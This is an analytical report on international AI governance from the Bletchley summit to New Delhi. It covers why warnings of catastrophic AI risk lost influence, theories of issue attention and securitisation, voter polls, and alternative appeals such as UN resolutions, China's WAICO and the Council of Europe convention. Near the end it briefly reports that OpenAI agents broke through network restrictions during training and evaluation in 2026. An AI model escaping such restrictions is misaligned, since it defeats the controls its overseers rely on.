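| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | All three | 12 / 18 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | Build a shared understanding of frontier risks and keep meeting |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Misuse and evasion of human oversight; "severe" in place of "catastrophic" | 20 / 22 | 27 countries and the EU | Work towards thresholds for severe risk |
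| Paris statement, February 2025 | None | 4 / 1 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Narrow digital divides; study AI's effects on energy and jobs |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | None | 0 / 0 | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | Cooperate through voluntary schemes on access, skills and science |

The Paris figure comes from the list on the Canadian site. Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (13 February 2025) reported 61 countries.

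Longer documents tend to have higher raw counts, and the Seoul ministers' statement is the longest of the four. The choice of Seoul text matters more than length, because the leaders' declaration uses "safety" only eight times and "risk" four times, and names none of the three dangers. Judged by what heads of government were willing to sign, the retreat began in Seoul, though the ministers' statement a day later partly obscured it.

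The table is consistent with governments having traded language about catastrophic risk for more signatures at New Delhi, where every Bletchley country except Nigeria and Türkiye signed. A trade doesn't explain Paris, where six of the 28 Bletchley countries are missing from the Canadian list: Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United States. Britain and the United States had done the most to put catastrophic risk into a joint text in 2023, and they rejected the Paris text, which left it out.

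### Why the danger dropped out

The hosts' priorities are the main explanation. A host decides whom to invite and largely what to discuss. Rishi Sunak had used that power to put loss of control on the agenda at Bletchley, while Macron used it in Paris to promote investment and access. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that officials in Brussels were already asking EU governments to endorse a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI a week before the summit, before Vance had spoken. Neither Vance nor the summit focused mainly on catastrophic risk. According to an Associated Press report in The Journal, his remarks clashed with a summit that was largely about disinformation and AI in the public interest.

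India's theme for the New Delhi summit was "AI for All". *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), from the Indian government magazine New India Samachar, describes the summit as advancing equity, access and global cooperation.

The change of government in Washington came too late to shape the Paris agenda, but it gave later hosts who wanted an American signature good reason to leave out loss of control. Joe Biden's administration had signed at Bletchley and Seoul. Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit and issued an order on AI within days, and Vance told the summit audience that the resulting plan would avoid an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". Britain's change of government, from Conservative to Labour in July 2024, explains much less. Twycross was still promising AI legislation a year later, and she complained that the Paris text had too little about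 security.

Money and rivalry also changed the mood. According to the Roll Call transcript, Vance said that more than half of an estimated $700 billion in AI spending in 2028 would probably go to the United States. Computing's *UK and US decline to back AI pact* reported the two countries' refusals alongside new French and EU spending. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening three-way rift over AI's future.

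In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap model that came close to the best American ones. Vance didn't name DeepSeek when he warned that cheap technology from authoritarian regimes means "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", but almost all listeners must have understood the reference. DW reported that Macron also favoured cutting red tape, although he still wanted regulation for the sake of trust. Governments that think they are falling behind have little interest in discussing when to stop developing AI. But the French had chosen the theme of action long before DeepSeek's release, so it can only have reinforced that choice.

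Pressure from developing countries for access shows in who took part and what they signed. New Delhi was the first summit of the series in the Global South, and its endorsers include Bhutan, Ethiopia, Fiji and many other states that were not at Bletchley. Most of them have no frontier developer to regulate, and their immediate question is whether they can afford computing power and trained staff at all. The governments in New Delhi put affordability and access at the head of the first pillar. This pressure explains what the hosts added better than what they removed. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda had all accepted the Seoul ministers' language on weapons and human oversight in a text that also covered access and capacity-building, so a summit could evidently address both.

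Evidence for the last cause, the lack of a visible disaster, is thinner. It shows most clearly in the words of people who welcomed the change. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, praises the New Delhi summit for moving from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. But the hazards were also theoretical in 2023, when governments signed a warning about them. Events after New Delhi are better evidence. In November 2026, following a summer of incidents, France and eight other countries signed a new Paris declaration. The text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), names loss of control. Macron was still president, so a change of host cannot explain the difference between the two Paris texts.

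### Gain or loss?

American business groups and free-market think tanks defended the new agenda because they thought the old one had been a mistake. Richards (2025), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, called Vance's Paris speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a rejection of precautionary, risk-averse regulation. Vance himself was a little more careful. In *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (lmmx, 2025), a tidied copy of the speech, he closes by saying that safety concerns would not vanish but that governments had to focus on the opportunity.

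The other argument was about representation. The Tribune's *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that Parmelin, the Swiss president, praised India for amplifying underrepresented voices, especially from the Global South. This seems to me the better argument, because a country that neither builds frontier models nor can afford to use them has little reason to keep attending meetings about their thresholds.

 

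Critics of Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement worried about reputation. *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), from the fact-checking charity Full Fact, made that complaint on the day the summit closed. The most official critic of the statement's substance was the British government, which objected that it left security questions unanswered.

The most concrete loss was the work on thresholds. At Seoul, ministers named abilities that could pose severe risks but left the definitions and limits for later. Leaders in Paris did not adopt limits or set a new date for them, and the New Delhi declaration did not revive the plan. Companies that had promised at Seoul to set their own thresholds therefore had no agreed government standard to compare them with.

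Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. When Parmelin spoke in October 2026, after the summer's incidents, his government was still refining the theme. As an example of how it would build on New Delhi, he cited a network for sharing computing power and AI research more fairly.

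## Why do warnings of catastrophe lose their hold on governments?

New hosts and a new American administration explain much of what governments left out at the Paris and New Delhi summits, but they explain less well why so few governments objected.

Political scientists have studied how alarm over pollution, nuclear weapons and the climate faded. Their theories overlap but variously blame boredom, bad timing, the lack of a disaster or fear of a rival. The differences matter to anyone who hopes that the renewed concern about AI in 2026 will last.

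### The issue-attention cycle

In his 1972 essay "Up and Down with Ecology", the American economist Anthony Downs expected his country's sudden concern with pollution to fade, because he thought public attention to most domestic problems went through the same five stages. Attention to catastrophic AI risk since 2023 fits those stages fairly well.

| Downs's stage | What happens | Nearest match in AI |
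|---|---|---|
| Pre-problem | Experts worry, but the public hasn't noticed | Academic warnings before ChatGPT |
| Alarmed discovery | People take fright, and leaders promise a solution | The open letters of 2023 and the Bletchley summit |
| Realising the cost | People learn what they would have to give up | The Seoul work on thresholds, which could have meant halting some models |
| Gradual decline | Some people lose heart, some feel threatened by the remedy, others get bored | Paris |
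| Post-problem | Attention is low and fitful, but institutions from the second stage carry on | New Delhi, with the scientific review and Britain's institute still at work |

Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through the issue-attention cycle if it hurt only a minority, if it arose from arrangements that benefited many people or a powerful few, and if it could not stay exciting. AI is an extreme case of the first two. No AI catastrophe has yet hurt anyone, and governments count on growth from the industry that creates the danger. Extinction is dramatic, but a newspaper can't report the same one-sentence warning as news every month.

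Downs's theory gives some reason for hope. He expected new institutions to outlast the excitement that created them, and he thought once-prominent issues could regain public interest from time to time. On this view, both the revival of 2026 and another decline after it would be normal.

Downs's issue-attention cycle has no timetable, so almost any rise and fall in attention will fit it afterwards. Downs was also describing the public of one country. France had settled on the theme of its summit within about six months of the Bletchley summit, which seems too soon for voters to have recognized the sacrifices involved and lost interest.

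### Policy windows and focusing events

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, wanted to know why officials suddenly take up a proposal they have ignored for years. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he interviewed people in and around the US federal government about health and transport. He concluded that three things develop more or less separately. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work up proposals (often long before anyone wants them), and politics shifts with elections, new staff and changes in national mood. When the three line up, a "policy window" opens, and someone has to attach a proposal to the problem before it closes.

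In 2023 the warnings had drawn attention to a problem, Rishi Sunak's ambitions provided political support, and officials could act quickly on a proposal to test models. At Seoul the ministers still had a problem and enough political support, but their thresholds were unfinished. By the time the thresholds might have been ready, the summit hosts had turned to other topics. Kingdon's account predicts that after a new scare governments will mostly adopt whatever somebody has already drafted, so dropping the work on thresholds may have set them back more than it seemed to at the time.

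In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland described one way that policy windows open, the focusing event, which is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign that greater harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or community, and officials and the public learn of it at about the same time. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that such events help groups that have been losing an argument to reopen it, but only if such groups exist. Hurricanes led to less policy debate than earthquakes, partly because an organised community of scientists and engineers was pressing for better earthquake preparation.

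By this standard, the Bletchley summit is surprising, because the warnings behind it did not follow a disaster. The incidents of summer 2026 come much closer to Birkland's definition, but AI still fits it awkwardly. Officials may learn of a failure inside a company's own network late, or never, unless the company reports it. Nobody could learn from an extinction, so governments would have to learn from near misses.

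### Securitisation and the fear of a rival

Securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book, is about the kind of attention an issue gets, while the three theories so far are mainly about how much. Leaders who securitise a danger present it as a matter of survival to win support for exceptional measures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) stress that success depends on persuading the audience, whether or not the danger is real. In macrosecuritisation, the thing to protect is larger than a nation and may be all of humanity.

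By this standard, governments have never securitised catastrophic AI risk. The Bletchley signatories accepted the language of catastrophe but took no exceptional measures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish threat language, used to demand emergency action against a definite danger, from risk language, used to call for precaution and steady management. They class the 2023 extinction statement as threat language on behalf of humanity. The Bletchley text, with its "risk-based policies", is much closer to risk language. So part of the apparent retreat after 2023 is the fading of an alarm that governments had only partly accepted.

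Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, asked in his doctoral dissertation why states so seldom take extraordinary action to protect humanity. The tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* includes the dissertation's abstract. He argued that humanity's security depends on agreement among the great powers because no world authority can act on humanity's behalf. In his account, two views compete within each great power: that humanity is at risk and states should restrain themselves together, or that the nation is at risk from a rival and should make itself stronger. When leaders fear the rival more than the shared danger, the attempt to protect humanity fails.

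Sears named three conditions that decide which account prevails:

- whether the distribution of power among states is stable;
- how much influence the people promoting each account have at home, and what interests they have;
- what political leaders themselves believe about the threat.

Sears applied this to the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–46), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–72) and AI since 2014. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a scholar's summary of research that builds on his work, reports that Harry Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control of atomic energy and that Joseph Stalin seems never to have considered it. The biological weapons talks did end in a treaty.

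Sears died eight months before Bletchley, so the summit series is a fair test of his theory. The claim that a country must win the AI race closely fits what he described. In that claim, the nation is the thing to protect, a rival is the threat, and speed is the exceptional measure, so restraint starts to look dangerous. According to *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, a Reuters report published by CNA, Donald Trump often answers questions about the lack of limits on AI by warning that American firms would fall behind Chinese ones.

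The argument predates his second term. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 American texts on AI. They counted 696 references to China in a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. Militarisation accounted for 10.67% of the themes they coded in that report, compared with 1.60% in Joe Biden's 2023 executive order. In 2024 a body that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence.

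The conditions Sears listed seem to favour rivalry over AI. Chinese developers have narrowed the American lead, which unsettles the distribution of power, and companies and defence agencies have at least as much influence in Washington as worried scientists do. Both accounts start from the belief that AI will be immensely powerful. A scientist who tells a president that a future system could overpower any state gives the president a reason to stop it and a reason to get it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who published a widely read essay on superintelligence in 2024, argued for getting it first and presented the United States as the defender of a "free world" under threat from China.

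Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think Sears draws the line between national and global security too sharply. If a government makes developers limit what their models can do in biology because it fears terrorists will use AI to make a pathogen, it acts for its own citizens but also protects everyone else. A rule that makes companies guard their models' weights against Chinese spies also makes the weights harder for criminals to steal. Even the biological weapons case supports this reading, because states dismantled programmes for national security reasons before they negotiated the convention. The most important factor is whether leaders think the danger comes from the technology or from the rival.

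Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that governments should try to securitise humanity's survival. They were responding to Sears (2020), who proposed a security policy to protect humankind. They point out that a threat is direct and looming, while a risk is only a condition that might lead to harm. If every such condition justifies emergency powers, there is no obvious place to stop. They also ask who would speak for humanity, and fear that powerful states would pass off their own interests as everyone's. A government with no frontier AI developer could reasonably suspect the same of the countries that own the models when they tell it what humanity needs.

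Other scholars think the cause is more general than the rivalry Sears blames. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) examine the 1940s talks on atomic energy and the climate negotiations of 1987–92. They argue that a system of sovereign states rests on the assumption that history will go on indefinitely, so officials tend to "eternalize" a mortal danger, treating it as something humanity can live with for ever. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears, adds that people disagree about whether a technology threatens everyone when it is new, and by the time they agree, too much depends on it.

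### Dangers without precedent

Warnings of AI catastrophe lose their hold partly because experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and even about what it would consist of. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median estimate of an outcome such as extinction, if AI reached human level, was 5%. Different people can use a figure like that to justify doing a great deal or very little.

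Experts and the press disagree about catastrophic risk from AI, so a minister who wants to delay action can find a reputable reason to do so. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one respondent thought the main mistake was to rule out catastrophe as impossible. Another thought the pressing danger was unethical corporations, and a third thought current methods would not lead to general AI. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on the public argument over extinction, describes a *Nature* editorial that called such talk fearmongering and a *Washington Post* article that called the risk "purely hypothetical".

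Nobody can point to a past AI catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that people engage with dangers they can connect to their own lives, and that almost nobody can do this with an AI takeover. In its test of messages on 1,063 people, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and extinction came last in every demographic group. Some of the researchers work for campaigning organisations and were looking for a message that works. The study also measured the messages' appeal to the public, which may not be what persuades a finance ministry.

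Some argue that warnings about nuclear war had more effect because the danger had a precedent. They explain the effect of *The Day After*, a 1983 American film about nuclear war, partly by the fact that its viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. But a precedent evidently helps less than one might hope. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* reports that many Americans and Russians have told pollsters that nuclear war could well kill them, but most have not named it among their country's biggest problems. In the 1980s, respondents explained that it belonged to the distant future and that they could do nothing about it.

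Warnings also lose force as time passes without a catastrophe. After the 2023 pause letter, companies trained much stronger models, and no catastrophe had occurred when governments met in New Delhi almost three years later. The signatories had not predicted one by then, but many people probably thought they had. Forecasters who do give dates take a bigger risk with their credibility. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) attacked two works of that year, including *AI 2027*, for treating disaster within a decade as nearly certain. El Louadi wrote before the incidents of 2026, but when a title contains a date, critics can always wait for it to pass and then dismiss the warning.

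A few years without a catastrophe should only slightly weaken an official's belief in a warning, but politicians rarely reason this way, and a warning that seems to have failed three years in a row is hard to defend when budgets are set. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that the alarmed scientists are right or wrong, and that if they are right, the chance of catastrophe is 10% a year. The chance of three years without one would then be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, compared with 100% if they are wrong. After three such years, her confidence in the scientists should fall from 50% to about 42%. If they had warned of a 1% chance a year, it should fall by less than one percentage point.

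The last difficulty is that some of the loudest warnings come from companies that sell the technology. People normally trust a warning more if the speaker gives something up by making it, and company heads risked little by signing a statement about extinction. JD Vance and the critics of Bletchley suspected the companies of self-interest. The public seems less suspicious. In a Politico poll, most Americans believed AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). But companies have still risked little with their promises since then. According to CNA, six leading developers agreed to voluntary safety principles in the autumn of 2026, with no stated consequences for a firm that does not comply.

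### Worried voters with other priorities

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, pollsters asked voters whether they were worried about AI and, separately, whether they put it first among issues. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) and National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*, which covers an AP-NORC poll, deal with which issues voters put first. CNA covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll on whether AI could escape control. Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control* covers a second AP-NORC poll, and WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) covers a Quinnipiac University poll.

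| Poll | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos (CNA) | Could AI get out of control and risk humankind's future? | 62% of voters agreed |
| AP-NORC (Daily Sabah) | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | About 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important |
| Quinnipiac (WSHU) | Candidates who support stricter guardrails for AI | Nearly three-quarters of voters would be more likely to back them |
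| Pew Research Center | Issues "very important" to their vote | AI 44%, the economy 84% |
| AP-NORC (National Herald) | High priorities for the next Congress | New AI laws about 4 in 10, living costs about 8 in 10 |

AI ranked eleventh of the 16 issues on Pew's list, just behind abortion and gun policy. It was very important to 54% of Democratic voters but only 34% of Republican ones, and Republicans held the presidency. Pew's question also favors lesser issues, because a voter can call every issue very important. Those issues do worse when people have to choose. Trippenbach and colleagues report a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), in which AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

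The Quinnipiac question was only about AI, which helps explain the apparent contradiction in the result. On polling day, the candidate with the better AI policy may have the worse one on prices. Some voters who care about AI also have worries other than catastrophe. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers, and in Pew's, 61% disliked politicians who supported data centres near them. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film *The Terminator* and said there was nothing he could do to control AI, much as people said about nuclear war in the 1980s.

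These polls also bear on Sears's theory. Slightly fewer than half of American adults thought it highly important for the government to compete with China on AI, while far more wanted AI kept under human control. If the race argument has prevailed in Washington, it has persuaded presidents and officials more than the public. A government can act against a majority's wishes on an issue like this because few people base their vote on it.

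### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics of Bletchley said that talk of extinction would draw attention away from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. If they were right, governments that put catastrophe first would give less attention to these present harms, and countries worried about them would have good reason to resist. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, registered their hypotheses in advance and tested the critics' claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments.

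Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant saw five headlines with short introductions, all about AI as an existential danger, all about its immediate harms, or all about its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not distort the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later experiments, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be.

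The extinction headlines modestly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised it by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

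One result did suggest that warnings of extinction distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, the difference fell just short of the usual standard for significance. The larger third experiment found no such effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so one or two chance results would not be surprising.

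That is fairly good evidence that a reader can worry about both kinds of harm, but weaker evidence about governments. The participants came from an online panel and read a handful of headlines, not years of news coverage. More importantly, a person filling in rating scales can give every danger a high score, but summits have limited time and ministries have limited staff. At Bletchley, present harms got only part of one opening roundtable. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly notes that the experiments leave open whether extinction warnings affect institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Studying that would mean tracking budgets and staff time before and after an agency adopts catastrophic risk as its subject.

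### Where the theories disagree

The evidence so far fits neither theory in its simplest form. If boredom were the cause, public worry should have fallen as the summits turned to other topics. But the 62% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll was roughly the same as in August 2025, before the New Delhi summit and the incidents of 2026. The steady figure is also a problem for Birkland's theory, since a summer of incidents should have changed it. Perhaps the incidents changed how much people cared about the risk but not what they believed about it. Pollsters could test this by asking the same question about priorities every few months, in quiet periods as well as after incidents.

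Sears's theory does not fit the timing well, because France chose its theme before Trump returned to office. Kingdon's account, in which a new host and unfinished proposals are enough to close the window, explains the Paris summit better. Sears's theory also implies that countries outside the race would emphasize the shared danger longest, since they have no lead to protect, but dozens of them endorsed a text in New Delhi that left it out. This is weak evidence against the theory, because India drafted the text and governments may sign a declaration that omits dangers they fear.

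We should learn more from what governments write after the incidents of 2026. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's method of counting themes could be applied to official texts from many countries over several years. If mentions of every kind of danger declined, Downs would be right. If danger stayed prominent but the texts linked it to "China" instead of "humanity", that would favour Sears. Relations between Washington and Beijing offer another test. If the two governments became friendlier and still accepted no limits on their own developers, rivalry would look like a weaker explanation. Uchaev and Kvartalnov's explanation, that officials assume there will always be more time, would look stronger.

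## What other appeals have brought governments together on AI?

Governments kept making agreements about AI after warnings of catastrophe lost influence, but they gave other reasons for cooperating. Some agreements promised poorer countries access to the technology, while others cited growth, human rights or secure supply chains. Most mention safety, but seldom the catastrophic risks that worried governments at Bletchley.

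| Appeal | Main promoter | Result | Support | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development and access | United States, then China | Two UN General Assembly resolutions, 2024 | Consensus | Non-binding |
| Development and access | Developing countries and the EU, among others | UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | Consensus; 117 to 2 on the panel's members | Resolution that created two bodies |
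| Development and access | China | World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 signatories, later 38 | Treaty |
| Growth | United States | Carolina Principles, September 2026 | G20 ministers | Non-binding |
| Human rights | Council of Europe | Framework convention on AI, September 2024 | 16 countries and the EU signed in the first year | Treaty, not in force by September 2026 |
| Secure supply chains | United States | Pax Silica, December 2025; San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Six founders; ten signatories | Declarations |

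### Development at the United Nations

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024, between the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The United States drafted it and more than 120 other countries co-sponsored it, according to IBNS' *UN General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on promoting artificial intelligence* (2024). Member states called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that respects human rights and speeds progress towards the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which include reducing poverty and improving health.

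China proposed its own resolution that July, asking the international community to help developing countries gain access to AI. *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией*, in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reports that 140 countries supported it. Both resolutions passed by consensus, and China had co-sponsored the American one. *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*, an Associated Press story in Asharq Al-Awsat, took this as a sign that the two rivals both wanted to shape the technology and were cooperating on the first steps.

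Neither resolution is binding, and "safe" is a broad term that covers both a model that refuses to help make a nerve agent and a medical chatbot that doesn't recommend the wrong dose.

The Assembly went further on 26 August 2025 by setting up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Member states had already agreed in September 2024 to create such a panel (UN General Assembly, 2025). The negotiations over the details show how an appeal to development can help advance other goals. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, wanted help with building skills and infrastructure and a real role in making the rules. The European Union cared most about the panel's scientific independence. Both got enough to accept the result, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council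 Equitable Representation*, though the Iraqi delegate warned others not to think that his group's "considerable flexibility" meant it had given up its priorities.

The United States let that resolution pass without a vote, but six months later it tried to stop the panel from being filled. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the 40 members by 117 votes to two. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, which gives the full count in *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*, reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China. Lauren Lovelace of the American mission said the panel went far beyond the UN's mandate. The Republic quoted her as saying that her government would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that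 authoritarian regimes might influence.

Even the panel's supporters wanted different things from it. The United Nations reported that China urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and Iran asked it to listen to developing countries, while Ukraine abstained because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the panel would let all states "engage on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

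The Assembly asked the Global Dialogue to host policy discussions and build consensus, and gave it no power to impose anything. According to eTrade for all, a UN-backed partnership on digital trade, the panel was to present its annual reports there, in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 warned of "catastrophic outcomes". Because the Assembly had asked the panel to assess risks as well as opportunities, delegates who came for computing power and training also had a warning about catastrophe on their agenda. That went further than the New Delhi text, and it came through a UN process that developing countries had backed for their own reasons.

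### China's organisation in Shanghai

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and 12 Asian ones, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026), and the total has since reached 38. The Business Times' opinion article *Waico* notes that no G7 or EU member was among the original 29, but argues that the organisation could still shape how the world uses AI.

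Xi Jinping presented WAICO as a response to the needs of the Global South. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that he promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. If China divided them equally among the 130 or so members of the Group of 77, each would get seven or eight a year, which is more symbolic than substantial. The offer may still compare well with what those countries get elsewhere.

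Reports disagree on how WAICO relates to the UN. China Economic Review describes it as an attempt to shape technology governance outside the UN system, while *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), from the Russian business site Klerk.ru, says it will use the UN as its central platform. Legally it is a separate body, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) calls it independent, though committed to the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the launch, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying in a speech that "every nation needs a seat at the table."

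The countries that signed WAICO's founding agreement want AI to be beneficial, safe and fair. In his speech the next day, Xi went further and asked countries to keep AI under human control, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). The New Delhi Declaration contains no such language.

But RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists the organisation's main planned functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. The list does not include testing models for dangerous abilities, and support for open-source models could make misuse harder to monitor.

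It is too early to judge how durable WAICO will be. In November 2026, while the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational, China became the first founding member to approve the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). A Russian decree accepting it took effect on 26 November. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, and one of its officials demanded affordable access to models and computing power and accused the United States and Israel of using AI in their war on Iran. Some other members liked the idea of the department, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

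### Growth

The US government prefers to appeal to economic growth, which dominated the G20 ministerial meeting of September 2026, where ministers endorsed the Carolina Principles. Governments have cited growth at every AI summit since the first, at Bletchley, but it has been near the top of the agenda only since the Paris summit.

Appeals to growth and to development both promise prosperity, but they call for opposite policies. Governments that want development ask the countries with AI to share it, whereas the United States, in appealing to growth, asks governments not to interfere. The Carolina Principles discourage new oversight bodies, so they leave less room for safety institutions than any other agreement in the table. They are also easy to accept, because a government can comply without taking any action.

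The growth appeal has an obvious weakness because countries also want to grow faster than their rivals. Speaking at the UN that same month, Donald Trump said the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and meant to stay there, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). At a Security Council meeting in September, the American representative rejected global governance of AI. China called for limits and close cooperation on safety, and its ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing view would help certain major powers keep their superiority through monopoly. China combined the appeal to shared danger with the complaint about access in one argument against the American position.

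### Human rights

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, was the first to turn an appeal about AI into a binding treaty. Its framework convention on AI commits the parties to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention* lists the United States, Britain, Israel, Norway and the EU among the first to sign. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, the day the Paris summit closed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* counts 16 countries and the EU as signatories after a year.

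The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, before it enters into force. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but doesn't count towards the three because it isn't a member. Four months later, no one else had ratified it. The Hungarian business site Portfolio offers two explanations in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Ratification can require a vote in parliament, legal review and new domestic rules. And once the treaty is in force, a conference of its parties would start interpreting it and monitoring how governments carry it out, which some governments may want to delay.

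Portfolio draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mostly as a signal. A government that signs can say it supports the first binding treaty on AI without changing much at home. But even before it ratifies, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties still requires it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

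The convention has more safety content than its title suggests. The parties must identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium. That wording does not exclude a catastrophe, which would violate a great many rights. But governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. The OpenAI agents that broke through network restrictions in the summer of 2026 did so during training and evaluation, which the treaty barely covers, if at all.

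Appealing to rights also limits which governments will join. In the preamble to the Council of Europe (2024) treaty, the parties look forward to working with other states that share the same values, and China will not sign on those terms.

### Secure supply chains

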